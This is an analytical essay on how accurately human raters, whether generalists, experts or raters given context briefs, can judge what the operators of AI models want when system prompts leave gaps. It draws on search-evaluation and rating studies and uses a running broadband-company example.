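Professional experience does not seem to stop people from projecting their own preferences onto others. In *Stereotypes and false consensus*, Roth and Voskort (2014) asked finance professionals and students to predict how much risk other people would take, given each person's demographic details and stated willingness to take risks. Both groups used this information but were still influenced by their own attitude to risk, and the influence was strongest in the experienced professionals. An earlier experiment by Leuermann and Roth (2012) also found projection, though young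 professionals showed less of it than senior professionals or laypeople. In both experiments the professionals predicted more accurately than the laypeople, so someone can project their own preferences and still be a comparatively good judge. However, raters usually have much less information than these participants had.

Guidelines could help by telling raters what to assume. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), for example, asked annotators to choose between responses as a particular famous person would. The instructions were to assume that a person who advocates certain beliefs will like responses that support them, and not to "overthink" whether the person might want to hear the other side. If two responses seemed similar, annotators could pick the one that was better in general. The researchers had doubts about the result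 because a two-question quiz gave little assurance that annotators knew enough about the person, and many annotators felt lost among the long responses.

Instructions like these probably reduce the influence of each rater's own taste, but they also give every rater the guideline writer's assumption. Raters' judgments improve if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the raters agree with each other more without becoming more accurate. For example, if a developer's guidelines said that companies generally don't want their assistants to discuss competitors, nearly all raters would pick response B. Whether that was an improvement would depend on whether the developer had checked with any companies.

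Working conditions probably have the opposite effect. Eyal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rely more on their own point of view when they have less time, attention or motivation to consider someone else's. Raters on five-minute tasks are at least short of time. They also get so little feedback that a rater who has misjudged companies for a year may have no reason to suspect it.

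Firms' quality checks may make this worse. If a contracting firm scores raters by how often they agree with one another, it makes sense for a rater to predict what the others will pick. The others are mostly customers like the rater, so the rater's own preference is a good guide. A rater could keep a high score for years this way without learning anything about what companies want.

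## How often do outsiders misjudge what a requester wanted?

No published study appears to have checked raters' readings of a system prompt with the operator who wrote it. In a simple design, researchers would show raters a real company's prompt and two responses to a question the prompt doesn't cover, ask which response the company would want, and then ask the company. But they would need operators willing to share their prompts and spend time judging the responses.

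The nearest work on the operator's side is *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of requirements that developers leave out of prompts, such as whether a travel assistant should remind people about visas. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application, partly from real prompts and partly from a language model's suggestions, and kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important. Models reliably met an unstated requirement in 41% of cases, but in only 23% when it applied only in certain circumstances, as a weather warning does. The researchers acknowledge that different developers would have different priorities. No business running such an application had a say in the list, so the results can't show whether the annotators chose what an operator would have chosen.

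The evidence on how accurately outsiders judge what a requester wanted comes from requesters who are easier to reach than businesses deploying AI models, mostly people who typed a search, reacted to a chatbot or answered a survey.

### Searchers and their own searches

Search companies pay assessors to judge results for queries that strangers typed. Like raters, the assessors have to work out what somebody wanted from a few words. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) tested whether the person who typed a query judges its results better than other people do.

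Researchers asked a large pool of paid US assessors to pick queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons. Seven rounds of requests over 19 weeks produced 23,530 queries. In six experiments, assessors then saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side, and picked the list they would prefer if they had issued the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors. Owners were not shown which queries were theirs, so they could recognise them only from memory. Owners and outsiders came from the same pool, so a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

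The researchers scored the choices on the principle that Google's own ranking is, on average, better than any reshuffling of it. In five of the experiments, they paired a list in Google's order with one they had deliberately made worse. The table shows how they made each worse list and the smallest number of assessors, judging one query each, needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better list.

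| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Saving from using owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The 1st, then the 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The same ten, with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
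| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

These numbers make the owners' advantage look larger than it was. Each choice scored +1 for the better list, −1 for the worse one and 0 for no preference. To detect a preference, the number of assessors has to exceed (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ mean score)². Because of the square, a modest drop in the mean score relative to its standard deviation requires many more assessors. In experiment 5, the outsiders' mean score relative to its standard deviation was about three-quarters of the owners', so detecting the preference took nearly 80% more outsiders than owners. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average scores of owners and outsiders differed by at most 0.049 in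 these five experiments. The difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5, but not in 3 and 4.

Experiment 5 most resembles judging a gap in a system prompt. One of its queries was "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", and the worse list came from the same query without "Mastercard". Outsiders have to guess whether that word mattered to the query's owner. Owners picked the wrong list less often than outsiders did in this experiment. In experiment 1, owners picked the wrong list about as often as outsiders but were less likely to have no preference.

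Chouldechova and Mease scored everyone against Google's ranking, not the owner's own choice, so their results don't show how often an outsider misreads a particular searcher. An owner could have good reasons to want the list that is worse on average. Outsiders can also judge general quality fairly well, so the experiments may understate how much these raters miss about an individual's wishes.

The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew in advance which list was better. Human assessors had previously judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements from live traffic were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outsiders were again negative, while owners were near neutral, as Google's users apparently were. The difference between outsiders and owners was also statistically significant. Google disclosed neither the change nor the traffic data,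 and the researchers found the case interesting because its evaluations conflicted, which was unusual. The experiment therefore shows that outsiders can share an error of this kind, but not that such errors are common.

### Predicting a user's approval

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often outsiders are wrong. The researchers collected more than 70,000 interactions with a popular Chinese AI assistant, from users who had agreed to share them, and labelled responses as good or bad based on how those users behaved. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, users pressed "dislike" only 65 times but repeated a question more than 10,000 times, so the researchers also looked for signs of dissatisfaction such as rephrasing, complaining, or moving on too quickly to have read the answer.

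Three people, each with more than three years' experience in customer service call centres, then judged whether the response in each conversation would have satisfied the user. Each judged a set of 50, half good and half bad, without examples or practice. They were wrong in 32%, 26% and 34% of cases, where guessing would be wrong in 50%.

Three people were right in 69% of 150 judgments, a small sample with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 language models not specially trained for the task, scored 75.3% on the full set of 2,000 cases. A model the researchers trained on about 17,000 conversations with users' explicit feedback scored 77.2%. Both scores are close to the top of the people's margin of error, so the people may be little or no worse than the models. The training probably helped a lot, since a related model from the same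 family scored only 64.3% without it.

People and models also erred in opposite directions. The call-centre workers recognised 72 to 76% of the bad responses but only about 65% of the good ones, so they somewhat overestimated how often users were unhappy. All 26 models underestimated it. The most extreme, DeepSeek V3, recognised 99.7% of the good responses and 11.6% of the bad ones. Raters who secretly use a chatbot to make their choices may therefore replace a human bias with a much stronger one in the opposite direction.

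Five of the models did better, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, when the researchers told them to infer the user's knowledge, goal and mood before judging. This seems to conflict with Eyal and colleagues' finding that imagining another person's perspective does not make people more accurate. Perhaps the instruction led the models to use clues about the user in the conversations that they had otherwise missed. A short system prompt usually contains few clues about a company's policies, so the same instruction might help a rater less.

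The 69% may be too high or too low for ordinary conversations with users. Language models had filtered the cases for clear signals, which probably made them easier than average. But some labels are presumably wrong, since a user who repeats a question may just have a bad connection. The three people might also have improved with practice.

### How well could anyone do?

Even a perfectly informed outsider would sometimes disagree with a requester's recorded verdict, because requesters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their own comparisons chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% if their original preference was strong and 59% if it was slight.

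If each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability a on each occasion, their two reports agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives a = 0.8, so an outsider who knew the stable preference would match a single recorded verdict only 80% of the time. This calculation ignores ties and relies on ten people doing a different task, so it is a rough guide at best. But if a similar limit applied to *UXBench*, the call-centre workers' score would be nearly two-thirds of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

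Operators could be more or less consistent than this. A broadband company with a written policy on rivals should give the same answer every time, while one without a policy may answer differently depending on whom you ask.

Outsiders do worse when what they know about the requester is barely relevant to the question. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave people a profile of a real survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had chosen. Three people judged each case, and the majority was right in 190 of 300 cases, or 63%. GPT-4 was right in 187. The human judges were highly confident in 42 cases and got 30 of those right, or 71%, so their confidence was at best a weak guide to their accuracy.

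Dong and colleagues point out that a profile often lacks the relevant fact. A rater who knows that someone is a doctor, for example, can infer little about what they like to drink. System prompts have the same problem. The phrase "bills and payments" helps a rater judge whether the broadband company's assistant should explain a late fee, but not whether it should quote a rival's prices.

It's hard to say whether raters would do better or worse with operators than these people did with users and survey respondents. In *UXBench*, the judges could read the user's own words, and presumably all of them had been customers of something. An operator is absent from the conversation, and few raters have run a business like the operator's. However, some gaps are as easy as the coding question put to a software company's assistant, and raters would nearly always get those right. The error rate would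 depend on how many gaps are like that and how many are like the question about rivals.

Asking raters a separate question about what the operator would want may help less than hoped. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate transcripts of conversations in which a system recommended products or other items. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable once the researchers combined several people's scores. But raters' scores for many separate qualities largely reflected one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rater who finds one response more impressive might similarly conclude that the operator would want it. The study measured how much outsiders agreed with each other, not whether they were right about the users.

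### Searchers' own labels at Bing

Microsoft has compared outsiders with requesters on a far larger scale. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes about 2.5 million pairs of Bing search results, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. The searchers themselves labelled the results as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search, so Microsoft could check whether other people put the results in the same order as the searcher had.

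Compared with typical crowd workers, Microsoft's best crowd workers were 19% more accurate, its employees 24% and GPT-4, with a carefully chosen prompt, 28%. Microsoft did not publish any group's underlying accuracy. But if accuracy means the share of pairs ordered correctly, typical crowd workers were right on at most about 78% of pairs (100 ÷ 1.28), since GPT-4 can't have exceeded 100%. They probably did worse than that, because GPT-4 is unlikely to have been perfect.

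Thomas and colleagues describe a misunderstanding that assessors share, so extra labels cannot fix it. People often type a site's name into a search engine just to get to that site. Assessors who don't realise this don't give the search engine credit for putting the site first. Microsoft can find such patterns because it has the searchers' own labels, but a developer without verdicts from operators lacks this check.

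The results may not carry over well to operators, even for GPT-4. Thomas and colleagues describe web search as in some ways an easy case, partly because judging the pages requires no personal, corporate or other restricted information. A rater would need that kind of information about the broadband company. The labels in these tests also came with descriptions of what the searcher needed, and the researchers expect lower accuracy without them.

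### Why rankings survive disagreement

Errors of this size affect comparisons of whole systems less than one might expect. Search researchers have known for decades that assessors disagree, and have kept using them because the comparisons come out much the same whoever judges. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, checked whether this still holds for modern search systems. Eight academics re-judged results for 43 queries from a widely used 2019 test collection, with two assigned to each query.

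The original and new judges agreed poorly. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.17 and 0.28 when using a four-grade scale. Reducing the grades to "relevant" and "not relevant" raised their scores only to between 0.31 and 0.44.

The judges disagreed partly because they imagined different searchers. One query asked about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, caused by cerebral palsy. One judge pictured the sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to understand what to expect. The other rejected nearly every result because they pictured someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the query shows which is right. Judges from outside the United States also had trouble with queries about American subjects.

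Yet the new judgments ranked the search systems in nearly the same order as the old ones. The correlation between the two rankings, Kendall's τ, was between 0.88 and 0.90. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the share that swap, so a τ of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs kept their order.

This happens because a system's score is an average over many judgments. Suppose raters misjudge a fraction e of all responses, regardless of which system wrote them. If a fraction g of a system's responses are actually good, the raters will mark g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e as good, which simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)g. With an error rate of 30%, systems whose responses are actually good 70% and 60% of the time score 58% and 54%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, but with enough queries the better system still scores higher. This supports Google's defence that it uses the GlobalLogic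 ratings in aggregate.

Raters can rank two models correctly even if they consistently misjudge one kind of question. For example, a developer might test two models on 1,000 conversations, ten of which involve a rival's prices. In the other 990, the first model gives 700 good responses and the second gives 650. In the ten about rivals, the first model always compares prices and the second never does, and the companies deploying the models don't want comparisons. The true totals are therefore 700 and 660, but raters who believe that companies welcome comparisons would record 710 and 650. The first model ranks higher either way, even though the raters misjudged every conversation about rivals.

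When a developer uses the same kind of judgment for training, each of the ten conversations matters. In the earlier example, where raters share a mistaken belief, 90% pick response A, which compares prices. A reward model that fits those picks scores A higher by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2 points, and training then pushes the AI model towards comparing prices in such conversations. Good judgments about the other 990 conversations may not correct this, because they may contain no information about rivals.

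Microsoft's experience also suggests that better labels matter for training. Thomas and colleagues say that when the company retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels and changed nothing else, search results improved as much in one step as they normally would in about six months. They don't publish the measurements behind this claim, but such an improvement would be unlikely if assessors' errors simply cancelled out.

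Stable rankings don't prove that outsiders understood the requester either. Parry and colleagues compared assessors only with other assessors, not with the people who had typed the queries. Older work by Ellen Voorhees, which Chouldechova and Mease summarise, compared people who had written search topics for a test collection with people who had not, and found that authorship made no substantial difference to how the systems compared. In Google's sixth experiment, however, owners and outsiders gave different verdicts on the same change.

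Rankings are also less reliable when errors favour some systems over others. Parry and colleagues found that search systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than others under the new judgments and often dropped. They suspect that researchers have used the 2019 collection so heavily that some systems now fit the original assessors' interpretation of the queries. A chatbot trained on raters' picks and then tested by similar raters could score highly for the same reason, even on questions where the raters misjudge what operators want.

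## Do expert raters judge an operator's wishes better than generalists?

If generalist raters guess badly, a developer can hire people who know more. How much this helps depends on which of three kinds of knowledge they have. Subject knowledge covers a field, such as telecoms law or medicine. Trade knowledge covers how businesses of a certain type usually work, including what they worry about and which department does what. Company knowledge covers one business's policies, its past complaints and its reasons for each instruction. Expert raters have subject knowledge by definition, and many have trade knowledge from earlier jobs. They have no company knowledge unless somebody gives it to them or they have worked there.

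### The lawyer, the manager and the generalist

Suppose a telecoms lawyer, a former call-centre manager and a generalist all rate the broadband company's two responses: A, with the price comparison, and B, with the offer of a call.

The lawyer can tell whether the company may push a customer who has asked to leave to take a call, and whether a price comparison from its own assistant counts as advertising. If one of the responses is illegal, that nearly settles the choice, because a legitimate company would not want its assistant to break the law. Legal training is much less useful when both responses are lawful. The lawyer may still dislike response A because an out-of-date price could lead to a complaint, but how much risk to accept is a business decision that companies make differently.

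The manager has probably handled hundreds of customers like this one. They may know how often a call ends with a lower price, how quickly a list of rivals' prices goes out of date, and which replies bring angry customers back. This is good evidence about broadband companies in general, but it doesn't show whether this company has promised its customers that they can leave without speaking to anyone.

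The generalist knows what it is like to be the customer and can judge as well as anyone which response is clearer and more polite, but has the least information about the issue on which the two responses differ.

So the lawyer and the manager should both do better than the generalist on some gaps, but for different reasons, and neither can supply the company's own policy. Most studies of expert raters don't separate these kinds of knowledge, so their results are harder to apply to operators.

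### Topic owners, experts and outsiders

The study that comes closest to separating the effect of expertise from the effect of belonging to the operator is from search evaluation. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of people who judged search results. "Gold" judges were experts in the task and had set the search topics. "Silver" judges were experts in the task but had not set the topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not set the topics. A silver judge resembles an expert rater, and a gold judge resembles an expert who works for the operator.

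The setting also suits the question unusually well, because the people whose wishes counted were doing a job inside an organisation, much like an operator's staff. The topics came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues explain in *The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection* that the search tasks reflected the work of the agency's science communicators, who deal with its public information.

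All three groups agreed poorly with one another. Experts who had not set a topic often disagreed with the person who had, so expertise alone was not enough to reproduce that person's judgments. Changing the judges had a small but consistent effect on the search systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that gold judges are preferable and that bronze judges may not be able to replace the others, because using them changed how the systems compared.

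That conclusion was a close judgment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the same paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008). The abstract there describes the same small differences but concludes that bronze judges "may be able to substitute", with some caution, though both versions describe gold judges as preferable.

Generalists do worst on technical subjects. Kinney and colleagues (2008) found in *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* that generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings than experts on programming and biomedical queries. Generalists also disagreed more often about what the queries meant. They often seemed to give up and judge pages by surface features, such as whether a page contained the query's words.

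A rater who doesn't understand an operator's business could make a similar mistake with a system prompt. The broadband company's prompt mentions "bills and payments", and a price comparison is full of words about money, so A might look closer to the prompt than it is. But Kinney and colleagues used experts as the standard of accuracy. They showed that experts understand technical queries better, but not that they know what a particular searcher wanted.

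In *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012) tested a rater who also had inside knowledge of the organization. The rater had worked at the UK's National Archives for about six and a half years and had run its search systems for about three. This employee and 73 online workers judged the results of two search engines on 48 popular queries from the Archives' logs. The online workers saw a short description of what each searcher probably wanted.

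The employee and the workers both ranked the same engine first, but the workers overrated the weaker one. The employee judged 81% of the better engine's top ten results relevant, compared with 51% of the weaker engine's. The workers' figures were 77% and 63%. When rating how satisfied they would be from 1 to 5, the workers gave the two engines nearly the same score, 4.18 and 4.08, while the employee gave them 3.90 and 2.60.

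The study can't show whether this was due to the employee's knowledge of the Archives, knowledge of the subject, or years spent studying how people search the site. Pay also differed. The workers cost $43 for about 45 hours, less than a dollar an hour, while the employee cost $106 for about three hours. Both the employee and the workers were judging on behalf of searchers who were not there.

### Care can matter more than knowledge

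Sakai, Tao and colleagues found large differences between two groups of outsiders in their 2023 paper *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*. Seven of the researchers wrote 50 search topics about things they wanted to know, such as why Google had fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and judged 10,333 pages for them. Five students at Waseda University in Japan and five professional labellers from a Chinese company then judged the same pages. Both groups could read the topic writer's one- or two-sentence description of what they wanted.

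The labellers agreed with the owners somewhat more than the students did. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect, the labellers scored 0.53 and the students 0.44 on the 25 topics for which everyone saw the pages in the same order, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Corrected Evaluation Results of the NTCIR WWW-2, WWW-3, and WWW-4 English Subtasks* (2022) gives a smaller difference across all 50 topics, with scores of 0.50 and 0.44.

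The labellers reproduced the owners' ranking of 18 search systems better than the students did. On a common measure of ranking quality, Kendall's τ with the owners' ranking was 0.74 for the labellers and 0.49 for the students, so about 87% and 75% of pairs of systems, respectively, were in the same order as in the owners' ranking. With so few systems, the margins of error overlap.

Neither group consisted of subject experts, and many topics, such as chicken breast recipes, didn't require expertise. Sakai and colleagues think the labellers did better because they had more experience and more reason to be careful. The students worked by the hour and left when the job ended, while the labellers had a reputation to protect at a company that would keep employing them. The labellers spent an average of 41 seconds on each page, compared with 21 for the students and 26 for the owners.

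Developers who switch from generalists to experts usually also change the pay and the time limit, so part of any improvement in the ratings may come from the extra time to think. Generalists given 30 minutes and a decent wage could achieve some of the same improvement without specialist knowledge of, say, telecoms law.

Sakai and colleagues also had the owners recheck 218 judgments in which an owner had called a page irrelevant but both outsiders had called it relevant, with at least one calling it highly relevant. The owners reversed 102 of these judgments (47%), often noting, in effect, that they didn't know how they had missed the page. One owner reversed 2 of 15 judgments and another 27 of 34.

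The researchers picked out the most suspicious cases, so this doesn't mean that owners are wrong half the time. The 102 reversals are less than 3% of all the pages the owners had rejected for those 25 topics. The owners also knew that both outsiders had disagreed with them, which may have swayed some. Still, an owner can overlook something that two careful outsiders notice. An operator that dismissed a response at a glance might also change its mind after somebody pointed out what it had missed.

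### Physicians and other professionals as graders

AI developers now use professionals to grade models in many fields, and two large datasets show how well these graders agree. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a model's response meets a criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians.

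The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so two physicians agreed a little over 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, because the physicians said "met" in 77% of all verdicts. Two people saying "met" at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Even on criteria about emergency referrals, where medical training might be expected to give a clear answer, physicians split in about 26% of cases.

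Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at what made physicians disagree. A separate panel of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

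Physicians disagreed about twice as often when somebody had left out a fact or phrased something unclearly, but no more often when medicine itself had no clear answer, presumably because they had learned how to respond in those cases. A gap in a system prompt is also missing information, so this is a reason to expect experts to disagree about gaps despite their training. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however, so most of it had other causes.

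The same analysis found no sign that physicians agreed more when they graded cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of professional work in *GDPval*. They asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation compared finished pieces of work, some by AI models and one by a human, without being told which was which. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time.

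The graders had better conditions than most raters do. They had plenty of time, they knew the occupation, and the request contained the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depended on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people, and they note that in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task is about. Even without these difficulties, professionals disagreed in 29% of comparisons. In a separate check, other experts reviewed work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that a grader had ranked below the human's, and in about 23% of their ratings they thought GPT-5's was better.

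Experts might agree more about an operator's wishes than about quality if they all brought the same assumption from their profession, but they could all be wrong. HealthBench measured clinical quality and GDPval measured the quality of work. Neither had its graders check their verdicts with a client or had generalists grade the same material, so the figures don't show how much the professionals' knowledge helped. The call-centre workers in *UXBench*, who misjudged users' satisfaction nearly a third of the time, weren't compared with generalists either.

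### The market for professional raters

Developers evidently value specialist knowledge highly. Bianet reported in October 2026 that demand for specialised professionals was surging, that pay had reached $150 an hour or more, and that recruits included investment bankers and media producers. By comparison, the median wage in the 2025 survey of US data workers was $15 an hour.

Advertised pay varies widely, though. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the rating platforms' public job boards, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles in law, medicine and finance that US residents could apply for, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at a smaller firm, Volga Partners. For law roles in all countries, the median ranged from $20 to $141 across platforms. Raters may earn less than these rates. The range suggests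 that platforms mean different things by "expert", since a law student might work for $20 an hour but a senior telecoms lawyer probably wouldn't.

A developer can afford many generalists per item but perhaps only one or two experts. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that one professional review of one piece of work costs $86 at median US wages for the occupations involved, and they think this is probably an underestimate. A generalist's five-minute comparison costs little more than a dollar. HealthBench typically had two physicians per case, too few to settle a disagreement between them.

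### A former employer's habits

Critics of this shift can argue that experts bring habits from their old workplaces. The former call-centre manager may have spent ten years at a company that never mentioned its rivals, and may assume all broadband companies do the same. Because the manager knows the trade, they may be more confident in this assumption than a generalist would be, and others may be slower to question them.

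There is some evidence that experts bring their own biases. In Roth and Voskort's study, experienced finance professionals projected their own attitude to risk more than anyone else did, though professionals still predicted better than laypeople. *Mix and Match* (2018), a paper on combining experts and crowd workers in search evaluation, points out that the former intelligence analysts who judge results for NIST may share a background and so a consistent bias. Crowd workers may be far more diverse.

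The claim about confidence has less support. In the National Archives study, the employee's average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 and the workers' was 4.12. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the workers felt much less familiar with the subjects. The study had only one expert, but it suggests that generalists can be just as confident with less reason to be.

The broadband example shows how often former managers could be wrong if they rely on their old employer's preferences. Suppose again that 30% of broadband companies are open and prefer response A, while 70% are guarded and prefer B. If each manager picks what their old employer would have wanted, and those employers are typical of the industry, the pick suits the company in the item when that company and the old employer are both open or both guarded. The probability of this is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%.

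| Who chooses | What they pick | How often it suits the company |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists who believe most companies are open | Always A | 30% |
| One former manager | The old employer's preference | 58% |
| Majority of five former managers from different companies | The most common preference among their old employers | 63% |
| Someone who knows that 70% of companies are guarded | Always B | 70% |
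| Someone who knows the company's policy | That company's preference | 100% |

A manager who blindly copies an old employer is still right almost twice as often as the misinformed generalists. Adding managers from other companies improves accuracy because their employers' quirks partly cancel out, whereas adding generalists who share a mistaken belief does not help. But even an unlimited number of managers could not be right more than 70% of the time, because trade knowledge covers only what is usual in the industry.

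The managers' advantage disappears if their old employers are not typical. Large companies have more former staff than small ones, and recruiters may prefer people with famous names on their CVs. Patwardhan and colleagues list Goldman Sachs, Boeing, Walgreens and the US Department of Defense among the past employers of GDPval's experts. If 60% of the available managers came from open companies, although only 30% of companies are open, one manager's pick would suit the company 46% of the time and the majority pick of five managers 43% of the time, so adding experts would make the ratings slightly worse. A contracting firm could guard against this fairly cheaply by recording where its experts have worked and balancing the mix, but experts are expensive enough that many items will get only one.

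Defenders of expert raters can reply that many of the things experts notice don't depend on which company deploys the model. A consumer-protection law applies to every broadband company in the country, and a dangerous combination of drugs is dangerous at any pharmacy. A generalist may miss such problems without realising it, just as the workers in the National Archives study did not realise how poor the weaker engine's results were. The operator may not have thought of them either. If "what the operator wants" means what it would say once it had the relevant facts, a lawyer who points out an illegal claim judges the operator's wishes better than a company manager who liked the response.

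This reply is convincing for law and safety, and the objection is convincing for most other things, such as tone, sales calls and whether to mention rivals. A single preference comparison mixes the two kinds of judgment. A lawyer who picks B may have seen a legal problem with A or may have worked for cautious clients, and the developer records the same pick in both cases. Developers could separate them by asking experts whether either response breaks a rule that binds any business of this type, and if so, which one. Another lawyer could check that answer, but it is much harder to check a lawyer's feeling that the company would rather not discuss its competitors, which may be no better than the former manager's.

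## Does a brief about the business help, or must the business judge for itself?

Neither the telecoms lawyer nor the former call-centre manager knew the broadband company's own policy. Somebody at the company could explain it in a context brief, a note that gives raters background on a business, its users and the reasons for its instructions. Or the company could look at the two responses and choose one itself. A brief takes less work, since one person can write it once for any number of raters, but it helps only if it covers the point where the two responses differ.

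### Six lines for the broadband company

The company's head of customer service might write the brief below in ten minutes. As before, response A includes a price comparison and response B offers a call.

| Line of the brief | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| 1. We sell home broadband. Most of our customers are partway through a two-year contract with an exit fee. | Slightly against A, since a lower monthly price can mislead a customer who would owe the fee |
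| 2. People who want to leave can call a team that can cut their price. | For B, because the call could save the customer money |
| 3. We have promised that nobody has to speak to us in order to cancel. | None, because both responses give the steps and B only offers the call |
| 4. Our last assistant quoted rivals' prices that were out of date, and customers complained. We don't want that again. | Strongly against A |
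| 5. We wrote "bills and payments" because that is what most people ask about, not to rule anything out. | Removes one argument for B, that rivals are outside the assistant's job |
| 6. Our customers like short, friendly answers. | None, because either response could be short and friendly |

A rater who reads all six lines of the brief should pick B, mainly because of the complaints about old prices and the team that can offer a discount. If the fourth line were "We are usually the cheapest and like customers to check", the same rater could reasonably pick A. The lines about contracts, cancelling and friendly answers would be useful in other conversations, but a brief with only those three would barely help the rater choose here. Similarly, the couples in Eyal and colleagues' study predicted better only on the statements they had asked about.

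Whoever writes a brief therefore has to guess which facts will matter, just as the writer of the system prompt did. The head of customer service, for example, is likely to remember a run of complaints but could more easily leave out a policy that nobody has ever questioned.

Reading these six lines would take less than half a minute of a five-minute task. The company could also add some of them to the system prompt, which would give the model the same information as the rater. That is usually better when the company already knows what the prompt is missing, unless it wants to keep the reason from users, who can sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions. A brief for raters is more useful to the developer, which wants to learn what companies with short prompts tend to want and can't rewrite those prompts itself.

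### What raters do with extra context

Nobody appears to have tested briefs written by operators. In the closest experiment, *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took users' questions that leave out something important, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and added follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the person has high blood pressure. People then compared responses from pairs of models in three conditions, with the added context given to neither the raters nor the models, only to the raters, or to both. Three people judged each of 100 questions for three pairs of models in every condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

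The table shows how many questions each model won by majority vote. The counts come from the published percentages and leave out ties and questions without a majority.

| Pair of models | Nobody had the context | Only the raters had it | Raters and models had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 33 to 40 | 38 to 47 | 48 to 30 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 47 to 30 | 39 to 31 | 50 to 22 |
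| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 33 to 46 | 33 to 45 | 43 to 30 |

Raters slightly preferred Gemini to GPT-4o without the context, but clearly preferred GPT-4o when both they and the models had it. Their preference between Gemma and Jamba also reversed. With so few questions, each reversal is only just larger than chance would explain, though reversals in two out of three pairs are harder to attribute to chance. When only the raters had the context, no preference reversed.

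The reversals therefore probably reflect how well the models used the context more than raters changing their minds about the same responses. That matters for operators because when the system prompt doesn't cover a case, the model still has only that prompt to work from, even if the rater has a brief. The middle column matches that situation most closely, and its overall results barely moved for two of the three pairs, though individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

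Agreement between raters rose by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points when they had the context, but the increase was statistically significant only for Claude and Llama, and only when the models had the context too. Agreement here means the average share of the three verdicts that matched the most common one. A two-to-one split scores 67%, so the starting levels of 66 to 71% show that raters often disagreed. The highest score with context was still only 76%.

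The reasons raters gave also changed. Malaviya and colleagues sorted these into surface matters, such as tone, length and formatting, and matters of content, such as correctness and relevance. Surface reasons became about 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had the context. This is encouraging for briefs, because without one, raters who know nothing about a company may choose between A and B based on politeness.

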